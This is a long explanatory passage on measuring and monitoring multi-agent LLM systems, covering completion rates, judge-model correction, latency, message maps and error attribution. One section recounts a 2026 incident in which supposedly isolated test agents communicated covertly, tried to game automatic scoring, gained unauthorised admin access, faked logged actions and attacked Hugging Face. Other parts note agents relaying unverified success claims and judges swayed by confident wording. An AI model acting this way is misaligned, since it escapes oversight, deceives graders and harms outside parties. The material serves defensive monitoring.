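In a multi-agent system, one agent can repeat another's false claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the payment agent wrongly reports that it has paid a refund, the planner may tell the customer that the refund is on its way. The trace then shows two agents in agreement, even though the planner only repeated the payment agent's claim.

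### Whether the same task would succeed again

Even a verified completion shows only that an agent succeeded once, and the agent may fail at the same request on another attempt. τ-bench introduced pass^k ("pass hat k") to measure this consistency. Pass^k is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

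If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Suppose the shop runs one refund request five times and gets it right four times. Five runs form ten pairs, and six of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Pass^k distinguishes between systems with the same average success rate. A system that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the others has a pass^8 of 80%, while one with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^8 of about 17%. The shop could improve the first system by having a person handle the kinds of request it always fails, but this wouldn't work for the second, because its failures aren't tied to any particular kind of request.

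Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. GPT-5 did better in runs by Cao and colleagues, solving 79% of tasks on a single attempt, with a pass^4 of 58%. But when they counted only successes without violations, no model's pass^4 exceeded 24%.

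Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models are more consistent. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in τ-bench and in GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the score measures predictability rather than quality.

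Accuracy rose over the period, while consistency stayed low in all the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. They tested single agents on two test sets, and a system of five agents could be more or less consistent than its members.

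Each live request runs only once, so to measure pass^k, the shop can replay 50 old requests five times each in a copy of the system with payments switched off. It can repeat this test whenever it changes a model or an instruction.

### Checking a random sample

Some checks need a person, for example when a customer and the shop disagree about whether an item arrived damaged. The shop cannot review all 1,900 reported completions a day, so a reviewer checks 200 chosen at random and finds 176 correct, or 88%. Since 95% of all tasks were reported complete, the estimated verified completion rate is 0.95 × 0.88 = 83.6%.

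A different sample of 200 would have given a slightly different result. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the 88% is 83.5% to 92.5%, or 4.5 percentage points either way. Multiplying both ends by 0.95 gives about 79% to 88% for verified completion. Halving the width would take four times as many checks.

The estimate depends on a random sample and correct judgments by the reviewer. A reviewer who reads the agents' closing message first may be swayed by it, so it is safer to show her the outside records first. The estimate also counts the 100 unreported tasks as incomplete. Checking them would reveal any that succeeded without a report.

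### Correcting a judge model's score

A judge model can read all 1,900 tasks, but it makes mistakes of two kinds. Suppose tests against human reviewers show that it passes 95% of correct results (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). It passes 86% of the day's reported completions. The passes consist of 95% of the correct results plus 20% of the wrong ones, so if t is the true share of correct results:

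0.86 = 0.95t + 0.20(1 − t)

Solving for t gives the general correction:

t = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.86 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.66 / 0.75 = 88%

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to correct disease rates for errors in medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models. They also show that whether the raw score is too high or too low depends on the true rate. With this judge, the raw score is too low when the true rate is above 80% and too high when it is below. If the true rate fell from 88% to 60%, an uncorrected dashboard would show a smaller drop, from 86% to 65%.

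The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Many methods for calculating the interval treat them as exactly known, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose the shop measured its judge on an earlier batch of 200 tasks, with 176 correct results and 24 wrong ones. The formula then gives a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 93% for the share of correct reports. That is slightly wider than if a person had checked 200 of the day's tasks, even though the judge read all 1,900. However, the shop can reuse the judge the next day without another 200 human checks.

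This correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge invariance" for this condition when one set of error rates is reused for different models. Suppose the shop gives its agents a new model that writes more confident messages, and the judge now rejects only 60% of wrong results. If the true completion rate is still 88%, the judge passes 88.4% of results, and the old correction turns this into 91%. Completion seems to have improved, although only the wording has changed. The shop should therefore measure the judge's error rates again after any change to the agents or the judge. A corrected rate above 100% or below zero strongly suggests that the old error rates no longer apply.

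The judge also has to be reasonably good. If it passes wrong results as often as correct ones, the denominator is zero and its score contains no information about the true rate. If it passes them almost as often, small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in the result.

Advani's results suggest that models used as judges can miss false claims of task completion. He measured how often a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where guessing would give 50%. None of the five judges exceeded 65% under any of the instructions he tried, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion.

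Judges can do much better on narrower questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and it recognised 87% of similar pairs and 97% of dissimilar ones. The shop could likewise ask its judge whether the customer's message mentions a second item, rather than whether the refund succeeded, and check the rest in the payment ledger.

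### When completion becomes a target

Suppose the shop's manager promises the team a bonus for a higher completion rate, and the team tells the agents to stop escalating. The agents now decide the 60 difficult cases that a person would have handled before, and get half of them right. Reported completion rises from 95% to 98%. Verified completion also rises, from 83.6% to 85.1%, because 30 more tasks end correctly. But 30 more customers receive a wrong decision and a message that their case is settled, which brings the total from 228 to 258.

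A target based on a judge model's score is even easier to game. Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, and this alone changed the judge's verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A team that adjusts its agents' instructions until the judge's score rises may therefore make the agents write more confidently without improving their work.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that reliability scores can also be gamed. They keep safety violations out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. The shop can likewise report wrong decisions and missing approvals as separate counts next to the completion rate. Someone outside the team that earns the bonus should draw and check the daily sample.

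## What do delays and message traffic between agents reveal?

The shop learns its completion rate only after tasks end. It can measure delays and message traffic while a refund is still in progress, without judging whether what the agents wrote is correct. Both are therefore useful early signals, although the same delay can have several different causes.

### Where the seconds go

In the invented example, refund R-4711, the order-lookup agent finished at 9.2 seconds and the policy agent's decision was ready at 18.5 seconds, so the inter-agent latency was 9.3 seconds. That time divides as follows.

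| Part | Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 0.1 | The message travelled to the policy agent |
| Queueing | 0.2 | The message waited for the policy agent to start |
| Model generation | 7.0 | Two model calls took 2.0 and 5.0 seconds |
| Tool time | 2.0 | One search of the shop's rules |
| Retries | 0.0 | No call failed |
| Waiting for a person | 0.0 | Nobody was asked to approve the refund |

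*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates the time for a model call as the delay before the first token plus the time to generate the output. If the policy agent's second call starts answering after 0.8 seconds and writes 210 tokens at 50 tokens per second, it takes 0.8 + 210/50 = 5.0 seconds. A call can be slow because the first token was delayed or because the answer was long, and the shop needs to record both the first-token delay and the token count to tell which.

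When the model provider is busy, requests wait in the provider's queue, and the shop sees only a longer delay before the first token. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 32 simultaneous agent sessions on a server with one graphics processor. The server ran short of memory and typically handled only 22 requests at a time, and the 95th percentile of the queueing delay reached 7.9 seconds.

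Tools and the environments they run in often take as much time as the model, or more. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, timed ten agent applications and found that these took a dominant or equal share of the time in five. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the simulated desktop took over 70% of the time. In the tests by Park and colleagues, tools took between 13% and 48% of the total. One system in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) needed about 80 seconds for a web search, including opening the pages it found, and about 3 seconds for a model call.

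These shares don't transfer well from one system to another. Chang and colleagues point out that either the model or the tools can appear to be the bottleneck in the same application, depending on which runs on slow equipment, and that the slowest part changes between requests. The shop therefore has to measure where the time goes in its own slow refunds. If its spans are nested, it must first subtract from each agent's span the time spent in the agents it called.

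### The critical path

The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest, so it determines the total time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the route from start to finish with the largest sum of step times. The operator still pays for every step, including those off the critical path.

R-4711 was a pure chain, so every turn was on the critical path. Suppose the shop lets the policy agent look up the rules while the order-lookup agent finds the purchase.

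| Step | Start and end (seconds) | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's turn | 0.0–4.0 | Yes |
| Order-lookup agent's turn | 4.2–9.2 | Yes |
| Policy agent looks up the rules | 4.2–8.2 | No |
| Policy agent writes its decision | 9.5–14.5 | Yes |
| Payment agent's turn | 14.8–21.8 | Yes |
| Checker's turn | 22.0–27.0 | Yes |

The refund now takes 27 seconds instead of 31, although the agents do the same work at the same cost. The rule lookup finishes 1.3 seconds before the policy agent can use the result, so a lookup one second slower would not delay the refund. If the lookup took three seconds longer, it would join the critical path and delay the refund by 1.7 seconds. An engineer who wants faster refunds should therefore start with the payment agent's seven seconds rather than the lookup.

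In a real system too, running time can grow more slowly than the number of model calls. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compared a single agent with a multi-agent version that made 1.70 times as many model calls but took only 1.31 times as long, because some of its agents worked at the same time.

### Medians, percentiles and parallel agents

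The median delay, with half the cases below it and half above, describes an ordinary hand-off well but barely reflects rare long delays. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool calls on a set of web-browsing tasks took a median of 1.19 seconds, with a 95th percentile of 70 seconds. If the slowest twentieth of those calls had taken ten times as long, the median would have stayed the same. A dashboard therefore needs to show a high percentile next to the median.

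A high percentile can jump even when no agent has become slower. At the shop, 100 of 2,000 daily refunds, exactly 5%, need human approval, which might take 20 minutes. On a normal day, the 95th percentile for the whole task falls just below this group and is well under a minute. On a day when 110 refunds need approval, it falls inside the group and jumps to many minutes. The shop can avoid this by measuring the wait for approval separately.

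Rare delays affect more tasks when each task has to wait for several agents. If each of n agents is independently slow 1% of the time, the chance that at least one delays the task is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% for 5 parallel agents and 18.2% for 20. *The Tail at Scale* (Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso, 2013) describes the same effect in servers, where a request that waits for 100 servers, each slow 1% of the time, is slow 63% of the time. In a real Google service, the 99th-percentile response time was 10 milliseconds for one server and 140 milliseconds for a request that had to wait for all of them.

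The calculation assumes that agents are slow independently of one another. If all five agents use the same model provider and are slow only when it is, just 1% of tasks will be slow. So if the shop finds that 1.5% of tasks are slow when independence predicts 4.9%, its agents probably share a cause of delay.

To reduce delays, Dean and Barroso also describe sending a second copy of a slow request to another server and using whichever answer arrives first. In one Google test, this cut 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds with only 2% more requests. The method suits work that only reads data, such as looking up an order, but a second copy of a payment instruction could pay the customer twice.

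### What a change in latency can mean

Suppose the median latency between the order-lookup agent and the policy agent rises from 9.3 to 15 seconds. The shop can't decide what to do from this increase alone, but a second measurement can usually narrow down the cause.

| Possible cause | Second measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy agent is stuck in a loop | Model and tool calls per turn | More calls, often with the same arguments |
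| The shop's system is overloaded | Queueing time and tasks in progress | Both rise, while each call takes as long as before |
| The tasks are harder | Latency for each task type | Little change within a type, but more disputes |
| The provider has an outage | First-token delay for every agent using that provider | A rise for all of them at the same moment |

Longer prompts can also delay the first token and so look like an outage. The shop can send the provider the same short test request every minute. If that request slows down too, the shop's prompts are not the cause. The shop also needs to account for the length of answers. Chang and colleagues found that the same kind of model call could take up to 30 times as long at one point in a run as at another, mainly because the amount of text varied.

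A delay can also have several causes at once. A provider's outage makes calls fail, the agents retry them, and the retries fill the shop's own queues. The queues may still be backed up after the provider recovers, so it helps to check which measurement rose first.

A fall in latency also deserves attention, because it may mean the system has skipped a check. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), three judge models examined each result, and on one trivial task they took 77% to 86% of the total time. Without them, the system would have finished four to seven times as fast, which would have looked like a great improvement on a latency chart. Measuring the number of checks per task alongside latency would show whether any had been skipped. R-4711 is a small example, since a refund that needs a person's approval should rarely finish in 31 seconds.

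### Message counts and repeated exchanges

A smooth refund takes four hand-offs, so the shop's 2,000 daily requests should produce at most about 8,000 messages. If two agents get stuck and exchange 400 messages about one refund, the daily total rises by only 5%, which could look like a busy day. Counting the messages for each task, and especially checking the day's highest count, makes the problem obvious.

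Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations describes two ways traffic can grow out of control. In a message storm, agents send so many messages that they use up the system's resources, and the task slows and eventually fails. In endless delegation, an agent keeps passing work to new subagents, which pass it on in turn, until the system reaches a depth limit or runs out of time. A message storm produces many messages between the same agents, but endless delegation produces a long chain of new agents with few messages each, so the shop would also need to count the levels of delegation.

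Agents can have good reason to repeat a request. The policy agent may ask the order-lookup agent for a receipt, then for another because the customer bought two items. A loop is more likely if the same question goes back and forth while nothing in the task record changes. Comparing hashes finds exact repeats with very little compute, but a language model often rewords its question, so the shop also needs to compare messages by meaning.

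### Declared and observed links

A communication map shows each agent as a point and each message route as an arrow with a count beside it. The shop can draw one map from the system's design and another from its records. The design has four links, one for each hand-off between the planner and the checker.

Suppose the second map shows 40 messages that went directly from the planner to the payment agent. The design has no such link, so those 40 refunds may have bypassed the policy agent. Suppose also that the payment agent made 1,700 payments but sent only 1,500 of them to the checker. The design includes that link, but 200 payments went out unchecked. An operator can spot both problems without reading the messages.

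The observed map can miss links that its sources don't record. Agents can also communicate through anything that one can write to and another can read. For example, the payment agent can leave a remark in an order's notes field that the policy agent reads later, without any message passing between them. To find such links, the shop has to log reads and writes in shared storage and match each read to the write it came from. It should also do this across tasks, because agents handling different customers' refunds normally have no reason to exchange information.

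### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI shows how far the two maps can differ. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another, so the declared map had no links.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an observed case. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were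 looking for a way to trick the automatic scoring. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scoring worked.

Within hours of the first message, over 50 agents had sent more than a thousand messages. A count of messages between supposedly isolated agents would have risen above zero more than two days before the attack accelerated on 11 July, but only if somebody had treated the shared service as a possible channel. A monitor that covered only the official tool OpenAI gives its models for working together would have missed the whole exchange.

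A map with counts would also have revealed a hub. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Other coordinators became more active later, so stopping that one agent might not have stopped the rest.

Counting messages can miss changes in their content. OpenAI reviewed a training run for the model most responsible for the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

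The figures in METR's report cover only the main message board, though the agents used others too, and a small part of the traffic is missing from the data. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their recorded actions, though the cases METR saw were only small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Whichever account is more complete, a communication map is safer if it comes from records the agents can't edit.

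OpenAI had noticed some of this traffic before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why the communication mattered. They might have understood sooner if the alert had included a note that the agents should have had no links.

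### Does a slow system mean an unsafe one?

There is little evidence that latency indicates unsafe behaviour. The timing studies above measured the performance of agent systems and did not test whether slow runs were more often unsafe. Solomon and colleagues built a fault detector that uses latency, but it also uses token counts, message frequency and other features, so their results don't isolate what latency contributes. They consider this detector suited to finding repeated steps, exhausted resources and tasks that stop too early. They use a second detector, which analyses the meaning of the text, to find agents that depart from their instructions.

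In one case, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, poor service did lead to a safety finding. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents made the shared service unavailable. OpenAI's responders investigated and discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. But the finding came only after a complete outage, when the agents had already had this control for over a week.

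The incident also suggests a link between long runs and misconduct. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. But task difficulty complicates the comparison, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. An alarm for long runs would have flagged many of the agents involved, along with any that were honestly struggling with a hard task. The shop can use unusual latency to choose which traces to read first, but it should check the task record directly for missing approvals.

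## How are errors counted when they pass between agents?

Suppose the order-lookup agent at the example shop opens the wrong order and reports a price of 140 euros instead of 160. The policy agent approves 140 euros and the payment agent sends it. The checker compares the payment with the order-lookup agent's details and finds no problem. All four agents have produced a wrong output, so the shop could record four errors, although only one agent made a mistake and one customer received too little.

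The shop can avoid this by counting the errors an agent makes separately from the errors it passes on. Suppose the planner gives correct instructions for 2,000 refunds, and the order-lookup agent gets 40 of them (2%) wrong. The policy agent accepts all 40 and makes its own mistakes in 39 (2%) of the other 1,960. An engineer who counted only wrong outputs would find 79 and think the policy agent about twice as unreliable as the order-lookup agent, although both make new errors at the same 2% rate. The policy agent could improve by catching the wrong inputs it receives, since it passed on all 40.

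### Three kinds of error

The shop needs different denominators and different checks for errors that software reports, errors of content and errors of coordination.

| Kind of error | Example | Unit and denominator | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by software | The payment company refuses a call, or a tool times out | Failed calls, out of all calls attempted | Status codes and exceptions in the spans |
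| Content | The policy agent applies last month's return period | Wrong turns, out of checked turns with correct input | Outside records, or a person checking a random sample |
| Coordination | A message leaves out the approval requirement | Faulty hand-offs, out of hand-offs that should contain the item | Comparing what the sender decided with what the receiver got |

A language model can also cause errors of the first kind, by writing an answer in a format the next program cannot read. *MASLab* (2025) tested one multi-agent method running on a small Qwen model and found that 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems were format errors. The rest were wrong answers. A team that saw only the overall failure rate might have tried to improve the model's mathematics, when a stricter output format would have helped more.

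Coordination errors are harder to spot because each message can look normal. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted descriptions of what went wrong in failed joint puzzles. A status code would not have flagged two of the kinds of error it found: an agent stated a wrong count without confirming it (64 descriptions), or assumed without checking that its mapping between symbols was right (29 descriptions).

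### Recovered errors and missed errors

A recovered error is one that the system corrects before the task ends. If the payment company refuses a call because a login has expired, and the payment agent logs in again and succeeds, one of the two payment calls failed but the task still succeeded. The shop should record both the failure and the recovery. If recovered errors rise from 100 to 200 a day while the completion rate stays level, customers notice nothing yet, but the shop is relying more on retries.

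An agent can recover from an error only if something reveals it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents by introducing two kinds of fault into their tools. In one, the tool returns an error message, so the agent knows to try something else. In the other, the tool returns an altered result without warning. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that a later tool call may contradict the false result in time, too late or never. Two agents that both fail after the same fault may therefore have had very different chances to notice it.

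Agents handle visible faults much better than hidden ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve faults and scored how well they handled each fault out of 10. The average score was 9.2 for faults in running a tool and about 4.8 for faults in the quality of the data it returned.

A low error count can therefore mean that the shop is bad at finding errors. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, runs that go wrong often finish without any hard error signal. The shop can estimate how many errors it misses by planting known ones in a copy of the system with payments switched off. If it plants 50 wrong prices and the checker catches 20, the detection rate is 40%. If the checker then reports 12 wrong prices on a live day, the real number is probably about 30. Improving the checker so that it catches 80% would double the daily count to 24, even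 though the agents are no worse. Planted errors may be easier to notice than the ones agents make, which would make the estimate too low.

### The MAST study

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count the failures of multi-agent systems. It introduces MAST, a classification of 14 failure modes based on a close reading of 150 traces. Human annotators who applied MAST independently reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then helped to label 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

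| MAST category | Share of failures | Examples of its failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking the result inadequately |

The shares depend on the set of traces analyzed. A smaller set of 210 traces in the same work gives 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. All of these figures are shares of the failures found, and one run can contain several failures, so 32.3% does not mean that a third of tasks fail because agents misunderstand each other.

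MAST's categories are also poorly suited to some comparisons. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied them to agents that can consult a stronger model. It labelled only failed runs, so its results leave out any coordination error that an agent recovered from. It also points out that several of the inter-agent failure modes cannot occur unless agents communicate. If the shop replaced its five agents with one, misalignment between agents would fall to zero by definition, even if more customers got the wrong refund.

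Later papers revise MAST in different ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that belong to different parties and keep their own private information. The systems behind MAST, by contrast, shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Three MAST failure modes do not apply in the new setting: step repetition, lost conversation history and conversation reset. New ones appear, such as agents failing to discover that another agent has a useful capability. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condenses MAST into four overlapping categories, each tied to a kind of repair. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a separate classification for communication failures and allows several labels per failure because the causes interact.

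Some cases are still hard to classify. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents making a joint forecast anchored on a midpoint as they tried to agree, and this behavior did not cleanly match any single MAST failure mode.

Other annotators have not reached MAST's level of agreement either. In *Repair or Resample?*, three people with software backgrounds reached a kappa of 0.62 on the main category. Two AI models labelling failures for *BenchTrace* (2026) reached between 0.23 and 0.64 on the failure mode, depending on the task, though with different categories. A change of a few points in the shop's share of coordination errors could easily come from a change of labeller. The shop should keep the same labeller and instructions from month to month, or relabel a sample of old failures whenever either changes.

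### Multiplying the agents' success rates

As calculated earlier, if five agents are each right 98% of the time, their mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of refunds will be correct. Multiplying the rates is appropriate because the agents do different parts of the work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that in agent systems generally, when each agent has its own subtask, no agent can stand in for another, so all of them have to succeed.

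The shop's reviewer found 176 correct results in a random sample of 200 reported completions, or 88%. That is 2.4 points below the predicted 90.4%, but the gap could be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that hand-offs added errors. The prediction implies about 19 wrong results in a sample of 200, and the reviewer found 24, a difference of five refunds. The standard error is √(0.904 × 0.096 / 200), or 2.1 points. If the true rate were 90.4%, a sample of this size would still differ from it by 2.4 points or more about a quarter of the time. The shop would need roughly 1,250 checks, or more than six days of samples, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

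A result that matched the prediction would not prove that the hand-offs work, either. If the agents tend to fail on the same difficult refunds, their own mistakes might cause only 5% of tasks to fail while the hand-offs cause another 4.6% to fail, and 90.4% would still succeed. Reading the traces of the 24 wrong refunds is more informative, because it shows how many contain five correct turns and a faulty message.

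The calculation also has to account for errors that are caught and repaired. The first four agents get 0.98⁴ = 92.2% of refunds right and 7.8% wrong. If the checker catches half of the wrong ones, the shop repairs them, and the checker raises no false alarms, 96.1% come out right.

When agents make mistakes on the same refunds rather than on different ones, a chain with no correction has a higher success rate, but this overlap can do harm when one of the agents is a checker. If the checker runs on the same model as the policy agent and misreads the return rule in the same way, it will pass the errors it was supposed to catch.

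### Amplification under different architectures

The most quoted figures on how errors grow in a group of agents come from Kim and colleagues, who report that independent parallel agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that central orchestration limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean that a parallel system fails 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because their single agent already failed 53.4% of its tasks on average, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%.

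Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 figure from the tokens in execution traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. For errors that a customer would notice, they use a separate task-level ratio, which divides the multi-agent system's failure rate by the single agent's. They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, though dividing the paper's average failure rates gives slightly lower values.

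| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level factor | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | none possible |
| Independent parallel agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Central orchestration | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Every agent messages every other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Orchestrator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

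The independent agents had no coordination failures because they never exchanged messages, yet they performed worst. Nothing cross-checked their work before the final step combined it. They left out previously established information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% under central orchestration.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives an upper limit on the failure rate for this arrangement. If n agents each fail independently with probability p, and one undetected failure spoils the result, the group fails with probability at most np. Three agents can therefore fail at most three times as often as one. The paper warns against using Kim and colleagues' figures in this formula because they average over different tasks and systems.

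The measured failure rate is lower than multiplying the agents' success rates would predict. If three agents each failed 53.4% of the time, independently, and any one failure made the whole task fail, 90% of tasks would fail. Parallel agents actually failed 63% of tasks. Their work overlapped and they shared a fixed computing budget, so this was not a clean test of independence. It does show that 0.98⁵ is a poor model for agents that duplicate one another's work, though it is a reasonable starting point for a chain like the shop's.

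Kim and colleagues also found that the trace-level factor had no significant effect on success once they accounted for other measures such as efficiency. The task-level ratio is more useful for the shop, which can measure it by running one agent and five agents on the same past requests with the same budget.

### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers use fault injection to see how a particular error travels, which comparing architectures cannot show. They introduce a known fault at a chosen point and watch what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that waiting for natural faults is often impractical because many communication faults are rare, depend on exact timing, or would be unsafe to reproduce in a live system. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool time out, or return a garbled model answer.

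Their own measurements concern delay. They added one second to a single message between two agents and divided the extra running time by that second. The average ratio was 1.3 in a two-agent demonstration and 59 in ChatDev, the software-writing system, where the median was 6.6. A few very long runs must account for most of ChatDev's average, and because the same task can run differently each time, variation between runs may explain part of it. These figures don't measure whether the resulting software was worse.

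*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked false content instead. It planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that adopted it. In chains, the share rose in steps as the error moved from one agent to the next. Agents that received the error from several others were more likely to adopt it, even though repetition adds no evidence. If each exposure independently has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three exposures will convince it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

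In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, however, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that an agent may reject, revise or adopt a false statement it receives. They injected errors into six kinds of workflow running on three Qwen models. The same error did more damage when every agent received it than when only one did, which is direct evidence against treating agents that share a source as independent.

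Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how much an error would damage the final answer, based on how each agent behaves. They ran each question with and without the planted error, and a judge model scored how much each agent's input and output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. From these scores they estimated how strongly each agent transmits a change. They multiplied the estimates along each path to get the predicted change at the end, and added the results when several paths led to the final answer. As an invented example, suppose the shop's policy agent transmits 0.9 of an error about the price, the payment agent all of it and the checker 0.4. Then 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.36 of the error remains. The full model covers several types of error at once, such as factual errors and invented content, and accounts for one type turning into another.

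The predictions ranked the tested conditions fairly well. Their rank correlation with the measured results averaged 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. Yu and colleagues then gave retrieved evidence to the agent their method had identified as the weak point. This raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, using 16% more tokens. The scores describe how far an injected error changes the text, so the 0.36 is not a 36% chance of a wrong refund. The tests used question answering, where a planted falsehood is easier to define than, say, a misjudged dispute about damaged goods.

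### Finding the agent and the step

After a failure, the operator wants to know which agent to repair and where in the trace to look. Researchers call this failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a wrong action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the task succeed. When a run contains several decisive errors, the paper counts the earliest as the responsible step.

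The Who&When test set contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did much worse, with best results of 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

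Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, suspected that the records were part of the problem. Who&When stores what agents wrote but not what they received, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its cases cannot be reliably attributed without that information. They collected 220 new failures with complete traces from three systems and removed information from the traces step by step.

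| Test set and available information | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace and the ability to re-run steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace but no correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |

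The first four rows all use the correct answer to the task at least part of the time. A live shop often doesn't have that answer, so the last row fits it best. If the last row's rates held for the shop's 24 wrong refunds, an automatic method would name the right agent for about 14 and the right step for about 6. That is accurate enough to suggest where an engineer should start reading, but too unreliable for a monthly ranking of agents by fault, because a method biased toward blaming the payment agent would overstate that agent's faults every month.

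Chen and colleagues also assign responsibility differently when a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and could still do so. They place the failure at the point where that agent misses it. In the case of the 140-euro refund, the order-lookup agent is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checker is responsible, provided it was supposed to verify the price and the shop could still correct the payment. The shop can use the first rule to find where errors begin and the second to find where its checks fail, but it has to choose one before comparing error counts from different months.

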